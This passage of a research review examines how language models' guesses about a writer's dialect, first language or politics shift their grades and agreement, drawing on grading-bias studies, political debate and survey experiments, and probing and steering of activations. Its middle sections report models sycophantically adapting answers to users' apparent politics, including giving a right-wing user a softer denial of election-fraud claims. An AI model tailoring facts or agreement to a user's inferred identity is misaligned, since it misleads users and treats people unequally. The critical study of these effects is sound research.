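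Hedges can also carry information. In one pair that the researchers treat as equivalent, one candidate says they know how to use Python and SQL, and the other says they are "fairly comfortable" using them. An employer could reasonably take the second candidate to be less experienced. This would be unfair to someone who hedges out of politeness, but the employer would be inferring it from what the candidate claimed.

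Hedging is also a weak clue to gender. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3, a difference of about one hedge in every 560 words. Even a model that penalized every hedge would penalize women only slightly more than men on average, though it could heavily penalize individuals of either gender who hedge a lot.

The researchers ran a smaller test of a stronger identity cue, omitting "a" and "the", which is common among people whose first language has no articles. Four of the seven models scored these answers significantly differently from the standard versions. The paper gives only p-values for this test, which measure how likely such a difference would be by chance. It doesn't report how many points the answers lost.

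### Graders told to ignore style

A penalty for style is easier to call a bias if the instructions forbid it. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) explicitly told their graders not to penalize grammar, spelling, style, informal language or non-standard English, and to grade only whether the content was correct.

The researchers wrote answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. In the informal version of one algebra answer, the student subtracts 5, divides by 2 and writes "and boom x = 4". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded the 60 originals and 180 rewritten answers from 1 to 10, one at a time.

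| Points lost by essays (Cohen's d) | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 (4.25) | 1.20 (2.29) |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 (2.30) | 0.90 (2.92) |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 (1.19) | 0.30 (0.64) |

Both models marked down all three kinds of essay despite their instructions. The d of 4.25 is so large mostly because the penalty hardly varied. Dividing the mean penalty of 1.90 points by 4.25 gives a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, so nearly every informal essay must have lost about two points. The d values for tweets are lower partly because those differences varied much more from pair to pair, so comparing d values between essays and tweets is not a good way to tell which models are more biased.

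In mathematics and programming, the same kinds of rewriting had almost no effect. The only significant result was a loss of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing when Qwen graded mathematics. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that models are more biased on subjective tasks. This makes sense, because a grader that can check whether an answer is correct has less need to rely on its impression of the writing. But both models gave nearly full marks to most mathematics answers whatever their style, which left little room for bias to show, so the mathematics result is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks.

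The essay result has a weakness too, because an essay's wording carries part of its argument, and a casual version may lose a qualification or a link between two points. The researchers intended to keep the content the same, but they didn't have independent people grade the rewritten essays under the same instructions. If such graders had also taken off a point or more, the models' penalties would look less like a bias and more like a response to weaker arguments. The penalty for grammar errors is the hardest to explain this way, since a misspelled word or a missing comma rarely changes an argument. It is also the smallest penalty, at 0.30 to 0.60 points.

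The experiment used only 20 synthetic essays, so it can't measure how much model judges penalize real second-language writers. Other researchers have studied that with essays by students whose first language is known. The results are still the clearest sign so far that a model judge may respond to style after a user has told it not to.

### A reaction to the writing or to the writer

Much of the evidence is consistent with models reacting directly to style, without inferring anything about the writer. In the grading study, informal language lowered grades more than non-native phrasing did, although non-native phrasing is much stronger evidence of who the writer is, since people of every background write informally.

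The tweets also differ in more than dialect. In one pair from Kondapally and colleagues, "He is upstairs" corresponds to "He up stairs", and "Night night" to "nite nite". Leaving out "is" is a feature of AAE grammar, but the spelling "nite" and the lack of full stops are not. The translator added the full stops to the SAE version. In side-by-side rating, the AAE version scored two points lower for articulation and three points higher for incoherence, but both versions got the same scores for intelligence, politeness and stupidity. These scores look like a reaction to messy writing. Across all the pairs, AAE tweets scored lower for intelligence, but the models rated all twelve traits in one response, so a poor impression of the writing could have affected the other scores.

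Translation can also change the tone. The AAE tweets are originals, but crowd workers wrote the SAE versions and may have made them calmer or more polite. Having AAE speakers translate original SAE tweets would show whether this matters. The AAE tweets are also not typical of Black Americans' writing, because the dataset includes only tweets that a statistical model attributed to AAE with 99.9% confidence.

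Hofmann and colleagues tested directly whether models respond negatively to any departure from standard English. They measured "stereotype strength" by averaging the association with African American English (AAE) for adjectives that students had applied to Black people in 1933, then subtracting the average for the other adjectives on the list. With natural logarithms, a strength of 0.1 means that AAE wording makes the stereotypical adjectives about 10% more probable relative to the others.

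| Text compared with SAE | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|
| AAE tweets | 0.097 |
| SAE tweets with random errors | 0.048 |
| Stories in AAE | 0.029 |
| The same stories in Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| The same stories in Indian English | 0.006 (not significant) |

The random errors changed about a quarter of the words and made the text much harder for the models to predict than AAE, but they evoked the stereotypes only half as strongly. If the models had been reacting only to the distance from standard English, the errors should have evoked the stereotypes more strongly than AAE did. Part of the weaker effect may arise because random deletions can accidentally produce AAE forms, for example by removing "is" or the last letter of "going". An error that doesn't exist in AAE, "he am going", did not evoke the stereotypes at all.

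Single features differed widely in how strongly they evoked the stereotypes. The habitual "be", as in "she be drinking", had a strength of 0.111, while the dropped -s in "she sing" had only 0.013, although a schoolteacher would probably mark both as errors. In the warehouse applicant's answer, "we be finished" should therefore evoke the stereotypes much more than "the truck come late". "Finna" and "fixin to" are both non-standard ways of saying "going to", but "finna", which is typical of AAE, had a strength of 0.070, while "fixin to", which is typical of Southern dialects, had 0.033.

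These results suggest that the models had learned associations with AAE in particular, because a general bias against non-standard grammar would be hard to square with them. But the researchers ran these tests only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which are much smaller and older than any model an employer would use today. The prompts were also about the speaker, so the results don't show whether the same associations affect the score when a model grades an essay. Nobody has run the equivalent test on a grader, for example by comparing the marks for two versions of an essay, one with "finna" and one with "fixin to".

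Even that test would not prove that the model had inferred that the writer was Black. "Finna" may have appeared near insulting words so often in the training text that it makes them more likely without any inference about the writer. The refusals by Llama 3.1 8B hint at such an inference, because they typically cited rules against profiling or judging individuals, although the prompt asked only about content. But words like "laziness" and "stupidity" normally describe people, so the list of traits could have triggered those refusals whatever the dialect. Researchers have to record the model's guess about the writer as well as the score to find out whether a low score depends on that guess.

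## Conversation experiments: how a speaker's apparent politics changes agreement

In a conversation experiment, a model talks with a user whose messages show their politics, and researchers record how much the model agrees with them. Agreement is harder to interpret than a grade, because a model can agree with someone for reasons unrelated to who they are.

### Three reasons to agree

Suppose a left-wing user argues for a higher minimum wage and the model agrees. The model may favour a higher minimum wage whoever proposes it, which is a position preference. It may agree more readily with left-wing people whatever they propose, which is a speaker preference. Or it may agree with anyone it is talking to, which researchers call accommodation or sycophancy. Only the speaker preference is ad hominem bias against people on the other side.

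An invented formula shows how the three combine. Let the chance of agreement, in percent, be:

agreement = 30 + 30 × (position is left-wing) + 10 × (speaker is left-wing) + 20 × (speaker is the user)

Each bracket counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The model then agrees with 90% of left-wing users who defend left-wing positions and 50% of right-wing users who defend right-wing ones. Of this 40-point gap, 30 points come from the position and 10 from the speaker's politics, though the whole gap could be mistaken for hostility to right-wing people. Accommodation adds 20 points to both figures, so it doesn't affect the gap. To measure the speaker preference, a researcher has to make both users defend the same position. If that position is left-wing, the model agrees with 90% of left-wing users and 80% of right-wing users.

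### Real debates with a model as the opponent

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They began with 5,376 debates about politics and economics from Debate.org, the site that Lee and colleagues used to test guesses about party. A model first gave its view of the question, then took one debater's place and answered the other's messages. The researchers kept the first message word for word and lightly edited later ones so that they addressed the model. In one debate, the model initially answered that the United Nations had the potential to keep the peace. After three messages from a sceptic, it leaned towards the view that the UN would fail in its current form.

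A panel of models sorted the replies into those that challenged the user's argument, qualified it, accepted it or amplified it. The researchers counted accepting and amplifying as "adoption". They worked out the debaters' politics from their profiles, which included answers to 48 questions about political issues. They also ran a version with simulated users, each played by another model that was given a political outlook but not told which side to take.

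| Adoption at the fifth turn | Real Debate.org users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | 37.3% | 70.9% |
| Left | 39.0% | 81.9% |
| Centre | 28.1% | 63.8% |
| Right | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Radical right | 3.3% | 18.6% |

The figures for real users are less reliable than they appear because only 362 of the 7,075 conversations had five substantive turns. Radical-right users made up 2.7% of the full sample. If they were equally rare in the long conversations, the 3.3% is based on about ten conversations, though the researchers ran each one with 16 combinations of models. The gap between left and right falls from 23.5 to 7.6 percentage points in a regression that includes shorter conversations and accounts for how far the model's first answer was from the user's position.

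Neither column separates the effect of the speaker's politics from the effect of what the speaker argues, because left-wing users mostly defend left-wing positions and real debaters also choose their own topics and arguments. The simulated users were consistently more successful, probably because they were instructed to keep pressing the model, whereas the real debaters had been trying to beat another person.

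### The same position for different reasons

Elbouanani and colleagues therefore assigned positions to the simulated users. For each of the 62 propositions in the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire, a model wrote arguments for and against from each of five political outlooks. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it because the state already does too much. The study included almost 150,000 controlled conversations in total, counting those in which simulated users chose their own side and some debates between two simulated users.

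The position a user defended had the largest effect on whether the models agreed, but the user's political outlook also mattered. By the fifth turn, the models adopted 68.4% of arguments for progressive positions and 26.7% of arguments for conservative ones. With the position held fixed, adoption was 13.6 percentage points higher for left-wing users than for right-wing users, and 27.5 points higher than for radical-right users. When the position was conservative, the models adopted 37.0% of left-wing users' arguments and 10.8% of radical-right users' arguments. But they adopted 45.9% of radical-right users' arguments for progressive positions, a higher rate than for left-wing users defending conservative ones.

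The 13.6 points may partly reflect the users' arguments rather than their apparent politics, because the users gave different reasons for the same position. For example, the models may have been more likely to agree with a user who opposed a tax because it burdened workers than with one who opposed it as state overreach, whatever the user's politics. The problem is worse for the radical-right users, whose instructions allowed ethnonationalist and authoritarian reasoning. A reply could support a policy but reject an ethnonationalist argument for it, and the panel would normally have labelled that reply a challenge.

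Elbouanani and colleagues also recorded how often a model that began on the opposite side of the proposition ended on the user's side, whether or not it endorsed the user's reasons, which avoids part of this problem. The gap between left and right on this measure was 9.4 points. But a better argument would also lead models to switch sides more often, so this result can't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the argument either.

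A cleaner experiment would use the same argument word for word and reveal the user's politics elsewhere in the conversation. The user might first ask for help with a speech for either a climate march or a gun-rights rally, then make the argument against the tax. If the model still agreed more often with the climate marcher, the argument could not explain the difference.

### Changing what the model has read

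Another experiment gives some evidence that the left-wing arguments were not simply better. Elbouanani and colleagues further trained two Qwen models on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok, using the same 52,304 subjects in both cases. They then repeated the debates with assigned positions.

| Left-wing users' lead over right-wing users (percentage points) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
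|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.2 | 14.3 |
| After training on Wikipedia | 13.1 | 8.6 |
| After training on Grokipedia | −1.2 | 0.1 |

The gap seems to have disappeared in both models. The paper describes the smaller model's preference as reversed, but the difference of −1.2 points is well within the margin of error. If the models had favoured left-wing arguments only for their logic, extra training on a different encyclopedia shouldn't have removed the preference, unless it made them worse at judging arguments. The preference therefore seems to depend at least partly on the political slant of a model's training data, though it could still be a preference for left-wing reasoning rather than left-wing people.

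The same ordering appeared in all four models in the main experiment, which were from the Qwen and Llama families. The Llama model dates from 2024. Elbouanani and colleagues did not test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok.

### Two debaters in one conversation

With only one user present, a high adoption rate could mean the model is accommodating that user. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore also showed the models both sides of the original debates, with all messages unedited and in their original order. A model that agrees with whoever is speaking should then not consistently favour either side.

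The models preferred the left-wing debater in 61% of the eligible comparisons that included one, and the right-wing debater in 33%. They preferred the radical-left debater in 52% and the radical-right debater in 25%. A preference for left-wing positions can explain this difference, because the debaters were real people defending their own side. A tendency to agree with the current speaker can't easily explain it. The models also favored left-wing users in the simulated debates between two users, where the researchers had assigned the positions.

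Human voters judged the original debates, and their choices varied much less with the debaters' politics than the models' choices did. The models preferred the human winner only 56.9% of the time. So either the models were more partisan than the voters or they valued different things in an argument. Debate.org's voters had political views of their own, so their verdicts are not a neutral standard of quality.

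In the same comparisons, the models also preferred debaters 61.1% of the time when their messages looked expert and 40.9% of the time when their messages looked poorly informed. Some of that preference is reasonable, since an expert's argument is often better.

### Users who never state their politics

Other researchers have found that models move towards users on both sides of politics. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model play five characters, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive, and discuss immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT and Grok. The characters argued for their views but never named their ideology. According to the abstract, the chatbots converged on the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations.

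That range probably overstates how often a chatbot changed its position. The simulated user decided when it had won and ended the chat with a code word. Some characters also held views that almost anyone could accept. The mainstream conservative, for example, believed that elections should be secure and that both parties should trust them. But the agreement did not come from the users giving way, since GPT-4o judged that the characters had held their position in more than 85% of the conversations under most conditions.

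The questions that followed each conversation are more informative, because their wording was identical for every character. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave a plain denial to the centrist and liberal characters more than 85% of the time, but to the right-wing populist only about 60–70% of the time. Its other answers to the populist gave much the same facts less bluntly, typically mentioning "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, it almost always answered "no", whatever the character's politics.

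The chatbots may have been responding to what the populist had just said about elections, without inferring anything else about the user. Restaurant recommendations are a better test, because the political conversations were not about food. If politics had not affected the recommendations, each of the five characters would have received about 20% of ChatGPT's recommendations for health-food and vegan restaurants, but the most left-wing character received 39%. ChatGPT had evidently connected the user's politics with a stereotype about diet, although nobody had asked it to describe the user.

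Bisbee and colleagues go further and suggest that chatbots pick up political cues that a model asked to classify the speaker would miss. ChatGPT expressed different levels of confidence in the 2020 election to the two conservative characters, while GPT-4o had trouble telling them apart when asked. But GPT-4o saw only their opening statements, so a fairer test would give it the whole conversation, as ChatGPT had. The researchers also describe their results as an upper bound, since real users express their politics less clearly and consistently than the characters did.

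### What a model assumes about the person asking

Most tests of a model's politics give it a questionnaire without identifying the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that models still infer who is asking and adapt to that person. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. Some prompts began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", some introduced the asker as a progressive Democrat, and some had no introduction.

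| Stated asker | Share of questions on which the models answered more like Democrats |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| None | 70–77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The models' answers shifted much more for the Republican than for the Democrat. The researchers' main measure compares a model's answers with the full spread of answers from each party's supporters. On that measure, the rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one. Much of the difference could arise because a model that already answers like a Democrat on three-quarters of the questions has less room to move left.

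Törnberg and Schimmel think that the default prompt already implies a left-leaning asker. When they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' answer 75% of the time for an unidentified asker, 87% for the progressive and 19% for the conservative. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the unidentified asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure. This fits their finding that introducing the asker as a university researcher hardly changed the answers.

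However, a model that treats the Democrats' answer as correct may also treat it as the answer a neutral researcher wants. The models also placed the unidentified asker at 3.9 on average on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. When the asker was a retiree filling in a postal survey, the answers moved to the right by only about a fifteenth as much as they did for a conservative Republican on the same questions. The experiment shows that a stated identity changes the answers, but it doesn't show that the models lean left by default because they tailor their answers to please a left-wing academic.

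A model could also read the sentence about a conservative Republican as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift. Bisbee and colleagues avoided the problem because their characters never stated an identity.

### Loaded words in a question

People also reveal their politics through the words they choose. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested this with POLI-SHIFT, a dataset of paired questions that differ only in politically loaded terms. For example, one question might use "undocumented migrants" and the other "illegal immigrants". The pairs cover ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

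The wording shifted the answers of all ten models towards the side that uses it, with an average difference of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. For the seven open-weight models (which anyone can download), changing the terms reversed the model's side in 16.9% of pairs. The figure was 4.2% for the three closed models, but they differed widely. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. All three came out in 2026, so some current models still show the effect, though others are nearly free of it.

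A loaded word is a cue to the user's identity, but it is also part of the question. "Illegal" implies something about migrants that "undocumented" does not, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that such differences are part of what they are testing. As with dialect, it is unclear whether the models react to the words or to the user. Here too, researchers could move the cue to an earlier message. If a user wrote "illegal immigrants" in one message and asked a neutrally worded question about taxes in the next, the term could affect the answer only through what it suggests about the user or the tone of the conversation.

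Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also added short biographies of the user to neutral survey questions. Across the models, answers to a stated liberal and a stated conservative differed by between 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B). The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. When models adapt their political answers to a user, they seem to rely mainly on the user's beliefs and much less on demographics.

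### Accommodation to both sides and a lasting gap

Three of the studies found that models moved towards users on both the left and the right, while Elbouanani and colleagues found them consistently more receptive to the left. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. Törnberg and Schimmel recorded how far an answer moved when the asker changed, and Elbouanani and colleagues recorded how often the model ended up endorsing what the user said.

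Suppose a model gives an unidentified user an answer of 3 on a political scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), and always moves halfway towards the view of a user whose politics are apparent. It will answer 2 to a left-wing user at 1, and 6 to a right-wing user at 9. It moves 3 points for the right-wing user and only 1 for the left-wing user, but it also ends up 3 points from the right-wing user's view and only 1 from the left-wing user's. A study that measured movement would therefore report that the model accommodates conservatives more, while a study that measured the remaining distance would report that it agrees with them less.

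This also casts doubt on one of Törnberg and Schimmel's arguments. They found that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right for a Republican, with a correlation of 0.80, and took this as a sign of accommodation rather than fixed ideology. Models that move halfway would produce this pattern, but so would models that answer as a typical Republican whenever they see the word "Republican", because a model that starts further left has further to move. Six models are also very few for a correlation.

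In Elbouanani and colleagues' data, adoption of conservative positions rose from 7.3% to 26.7% between the first and fifth turns, and adoption of progressive ones rose from 40.3% to 68.4%. Continued argument made the models more agreeable to both sides, but the gap between the positions grew from 33 to about 42 percentage points.

In POLI-SHIFT, the models moved further to the left than to the right, whereas the halfway rule predicts that a left-leaning model should move further for right-wing cues. Compared with their answers to neutral survey questions, loaded wording and assumptions moved the models 0.74 points towards the side that liberal biographies also favoured and 0.23 points towards the opposite side. Part of the reason may be that many of the loaded prompts were new statements instead of rewordings of the survey questions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of slant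 from the effect of content.

Differences between models are probably another cause of the conflict. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations in which a user revealed an opinion through small talk, asked a question and twice pressed for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 took a position and adapted it to each user. Google's Gemma 4 refused to take a position with almost every user. Grok 4.3 moved towards conservatives' views but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude Opus 4.8 answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time, without moving towards their views, and rarely answered anyone else. All six systems agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza, so even those that held back on abortion could adapt to a user's opinion.

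An average can hide these policies. A model that answers liberals with a 2 out of 10 and conservatives with an 8 averages 5, the same as a model that refuses everyone and is scored at the midpoint. Timoneda also found that Grok's accommodation extended to gun control, which the users had not mentioned before. This resembles ChatGPT's restaurant recommendations, because Grok seems to have inferred the user's broader politics from one opinion.

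### The user and the author of a text

In all these experiments, the people whose politics mattered were addressing the model. A model used as a judge more often reads a text by someone outside the conversation, such as a pupil whose essay a teacher has pasted in. The last bracket in the invented formula is then 0 for every author. The model should largely stop accommodating the author, but any preference it has for a position or a kind of speaker remains.

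The lasting gap is therefore more relevant to grading than the accommodation is. The debates with two users come closest to a judge's task, because the model has to choose between two people instead of pleasing one. But both debaters take part in the conversation, and a model may treat a participant differently from the author of a submitted essay. An experiment that changed only the person who pastes in the essay would show how much accommodation to the user affects a grade.

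A model that grades essays could adjust its grades to suit the politics of the person who asks for them. POLI-SHIFT suggests that if a teacher's instructions refer to "illegal immigrants", some models might grade essays in favour of strict border controls more generously, although the researchers tested answers to questions, not grades. In an automated pipeline, the instructions may contain no political cues. The closest condition in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment is the prompt without an introduction, where all six models answered more like Democrats on most of the questions. A conservative may pull a chatbot's answers to the right by arguing with it, but has no chance to do so with an automated grader, so the model's default leaning could affect their mark more.

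## Studies that measure both the guess and the judgment

The experiments so far don't show whether a model's guess about an author causes the differences in its scores, or whether the writing affects the guess and the scores separately. To connect the two, researchers need at least a guess and a score for the same text.

### GPT-4o as guesser and grader

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, obtained both a guess about the writer and a judgment of the essay from GPT-4o. They used a public collection of over 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, which includes each student's gender, whether they are a native English speaker, and a score from 1 to 6 given by trained raters. The researchers kept only six topics, including phones in school and distance learning, because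 the others relied on source articles or lacked demographic information. They tested GPT-4o on 5,592 essays and set others aside as examples for the prompts.

GPT-4o received each essay in three separate sessions. In one it guessed the writer's gender, and in another the writer's first language. It could answer "uncertain" to either question. In the third it scored the essay, using a prompt that included the scoring guide and three sample essays. The researchers ran each task five times with reworded prompts, then took the majority guess and the average score.

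| Range across the six topics | Gender | First language |
|---|---|---|
| Essays with a definite guess | 4–14% | 97–99.8% |
| Accuracy of the definite guesses | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.87 |
| Accuracy of always naming the larger group | 0.50–0.54 | 0.75–0.97 |

When GPT-4o named a student's gender, it was usually right, but it named one for only about one essay in twelve. Those may be mostly essays in which students mention being a boy or a girl.

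In five of the six topics, GPT-4o's guesses about first language were less accurate than the simple rule of calling every writer a native speaker (last row). For the essays about phones, its accuracy was 79%, while 96% of the writers were native speakers. It beat the rule only on distance learning (86% against 75%), where a quarter of the writers were non-native. The guesses could still contain information, because a model can find most of the few non-native writers and still score below the rule by misclassifying some of the many native ones.

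### What the interaction term measures

Yang and colleagues then looked at GPT-4o's scoring errors, meaning the differences between its scores and the human raters' scores. They fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the error from facts about each essay. For all six topics together, it was:

error = 0.457 − 0.084 × N − 0.163 × C + 0.502 × N × C

N is 1 for a non-native writer and 0 for a native one. C is 1 if GPT-4o guessed the writer's first language correctly and 0 otherwise. The last term, the interaction term, is zero unless the writer is non-native and GPT-4o guessed their first language correctly. It measures how much the effect of a correct guess differs between native and non-native writers.

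When the model guesses correctly, its scoring error is smaller for native writers (0.294 instead of 0.457) but larger for non-native writers (0.712 instead of 0.373). These changes, −0.163 and +0.339, differ by 0.502, which is the value in the formula. Yang and colleagues conclude that scoring errors for non-native writers increase when the model correctly identifies them.

But a grader doesn't know whether its guess is correct, so it can react only to the guess itself. GPT-4o rarely answered "uncertain" about first language, which means that nearly all the incorrect cases are wrong guesses, and the same results can be sorted by what GPT-4o guessed:

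| Expected scoring error | All six topics | Distance learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Native writer, guessed native | 0.294 | 0.688 |
| Non-native writer, guessed native | 0.373 | 0.604 |
| Native writer, guessed non-native | 0.457 | 1.083 |
| Non-native writer, guessed non-native | 0.712 | 0.929 |

In both groups, errors are larger when GPT-4o guessed "non-native". This is clearest for distance learning, the topic two-thirds of the non-native writers wrote about. On that topic, the guess is associated with a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 points, and the writer's actual first language makes much less difference. We would expect this pattern if GPT-4o were reacting to who the author seems to be.

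The pattern does not hold for every topic. The interaction was positive and significant for three topics, not significant for two, and negative for compulsory extracurricular activities (−0.490). Every topic except distance learning had between 26 and 60 non-native writers, so these results are imprecise. The errors must be signed, because some of the averages are below zero, but the paper doesn't say whether a positive error means that GPT-4o's score was too high or too low. We therefore can't tell from the regression whether the non-native writers lost or gained marks.

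### Why the guess may not be the cause

Essays with many traces of another language are easier to identify as non-native, and GPT-4o may also score them differently because of the traces themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all essays have strong traces, and that a model scores essays without using any guess about the writer. Its scores are off by 0.7 points for essays with strong traces and 0.3 for the others. When asked about the writer's first language, the same model answers "non-native" for 80% of the essays with strong traces and 20% of the others. Its average error is then 0.62 points for the essays it calls non-native and 0.38 for the rest, even though the guess did not affect any score.

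Real differences in proficiency make this more plausible. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) notes that a first language affects how people organize an essay, the words they choose and the errors they make, and that the groups in a widely used set of TOEFL essays differ in their command of English. Yang and colleagues measured GPT-4o's scoring errors against human scores, so weaker writing would not produce a scoring error if GPT-4o and the raters judged it alike. But if GPT-4o gives grammar more weight than the raters do, its scores will differ most from theirs on essays with many grammatical mistakes.

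The results for gender also support this explanation. Errors were about 0.3 points higher when GPT-4o had guessed the gender correctly, and the increase was nearly the same for both genders. A bias for or against one gender should affect boys and girls differently. It seems more likely that essays revealing the writer's gender are unusual in other ways, perhaps because they are more personal, and that GPT-4o scores them differently from human raters.

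Researchers could compare essays with similar numbers of grammatical mistakes, but they can't match essays on everything that might affect both the model's guess about the author and its score. An experiment that changes the guess without changing the essay would avoid this problem. Since the guess may never appear in the model's output, researchers have to find it inside the model.

### Linear probes

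As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for each word or part of a word. These numbers are called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a fact, such as the author's party, from the activations. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

probe score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b from examples with known answers. The weights describe a direction, and the probe's score rises if the activations move in that direction.

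In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Evans and Schein looked for a political direction in three open models. They wrote 552 prompts, each asking for a statement by a named American politician, and recorded the activations of the models' attention heads, small components that relate words to one another. For each head, they trained a probe to predict the politician's ideology score, which political scientists calculate from votes in Congress. For politicians left out of the training, the best probes' predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. Without further training, the probes for Llama 2 also ranked news outlets from left to right, with a correlation of 0.80.

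Those prompts named the politician, so the models did not have to infer anything from writing. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) tested whether a model represents an unnamed author's party, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When asked for the author's party, Llama 3.1 8B was right 64.4% of the time. A probe on one of its middle layers reached an AUC of 0.945, meaning that it would score a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time. The parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores followed bell curves and the parties were equally common, that gap would allow an accuracy of about 83%, which, unlike the AUC, can be compared with the 64.4%.

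Tam concludes that the model encodes much more about party than it reports. This is probably true, but the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled tweets by members of Congress, while the model had to answer without examples. Tam also doesn't mention testing the probe on politicians whose tweets were not in its training data, so it may have learned some individuals' habits and favourite subjects.

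Other researchers have used probes to study what a chatbot represents about its user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) read users' demographics from Llama 2's activations. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) did this at several points in a conversation, including for users who never stated their demographics. Both added the words "I think the [attribute] of this user is" before recording the activations. Those words prompt the model to guess, so these probes can't show that it would have guessed without them.

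A model also does not always use the information that a probe detects. In *Ideology as a Problem* (2026), by Xia, Tang and Li, Qwen 2.5 7B's activations for political tweets were ordered roughly from politically left to right, but the model labelled nearly all the tweets "left". The researchers raised its accuracy from 45% to 66% by using the activations to adjust its final answers, without changing the activations.

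### Steering: generated text

To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers can change the activations and watch the output. This is called steering. In its simplest form, they add a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

The number α sets the strength of the push, and its sign determines whether the model moves left or right, for example.

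Kim and colleagues steered their models during the writing of short essays on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. Stronger pushes to the right produced more conservative essays, with a correlation of 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models. Tam had Llama complete sentences such as "Medicare for All would". A push to the left produced text praising the policy as fairer, and a push to the right produced text describing it as a nightmare for taxpayers.

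Both experiments show that the political direction affects what a model writes, but neither tested how a model evaluates someone else's text. Tam argues that models infer users' politics and adapt to them, but the steering experiment had no users whose politics the model could infer.

*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) comes closer to studying what a model assumes about another person. It trained probes for assumptions about the user, such as whether the user wants emotional support, and steered the model along the probes' directions to change how sycophantic its replies were. The paper warns that these directions may capture features of the user's language that merely accompany the assumption, the same problem as with the students' essays.

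### Steering: judgments and decisions

In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) steered three models while they judged whether each of 240 fixed statements leaned liberal or conservative. GPT-4o mini had written the statements, on subjects such as abortion and the border wall, in the voices of 40 members of Congress. Zhang used the same kind of direction that Kim and colleagues had found. Llama 2 called more of the statements conservative when steered left and more of them liberal when steered right.

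Steering thus changed how a model judged the same texts, but probably by changing the model's own viewpoint, as Zhang argues, rather than its impression of the authors. If Llama 2 had come to see the authors as more left-wing, it should have called their statements more liberal, but it did the opposite. Llama 3.1 mostly did call statements more liberal when steered left, but the experiment can't show whether its impression of the authors had changed. A single left–right direction may combine the model's stance with the author's, and Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that political concepts with only one axis can be confounded in this way.

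*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that steering models along an "expertise" direction changed how often they hired applicants whose names suggested their race and gender. This shows that a model's impression of competence affects its decision, as it should in hiring. Showing bias would require evidence that an applicant's apparent race or gender had changed that impression.

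*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) came closest to testing whether an inferred identity causes a decision. Nguyen and Tan gave small open models invented university applications, each listing a name, a grade average, and the number of clubs and strong recommendation letters. The prompt never stated the applicant's race, but names such as Connor and Lakesha suggested it. Gemma 2B admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names.

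Their measure of bias compares the decisions for four applicants with the same qualifications but different races. It counts each admission as 1 and each rejection as 0, takes the standard deviation of the four decisions, averages this over all sets of qualifications and multiplies by 100. A model that always admitted two races and rejected the other two would score 50. Gemma's score of 13.54 implies that the name's apparent race changed at least one of the four decisions for roughly 30% of the sets.

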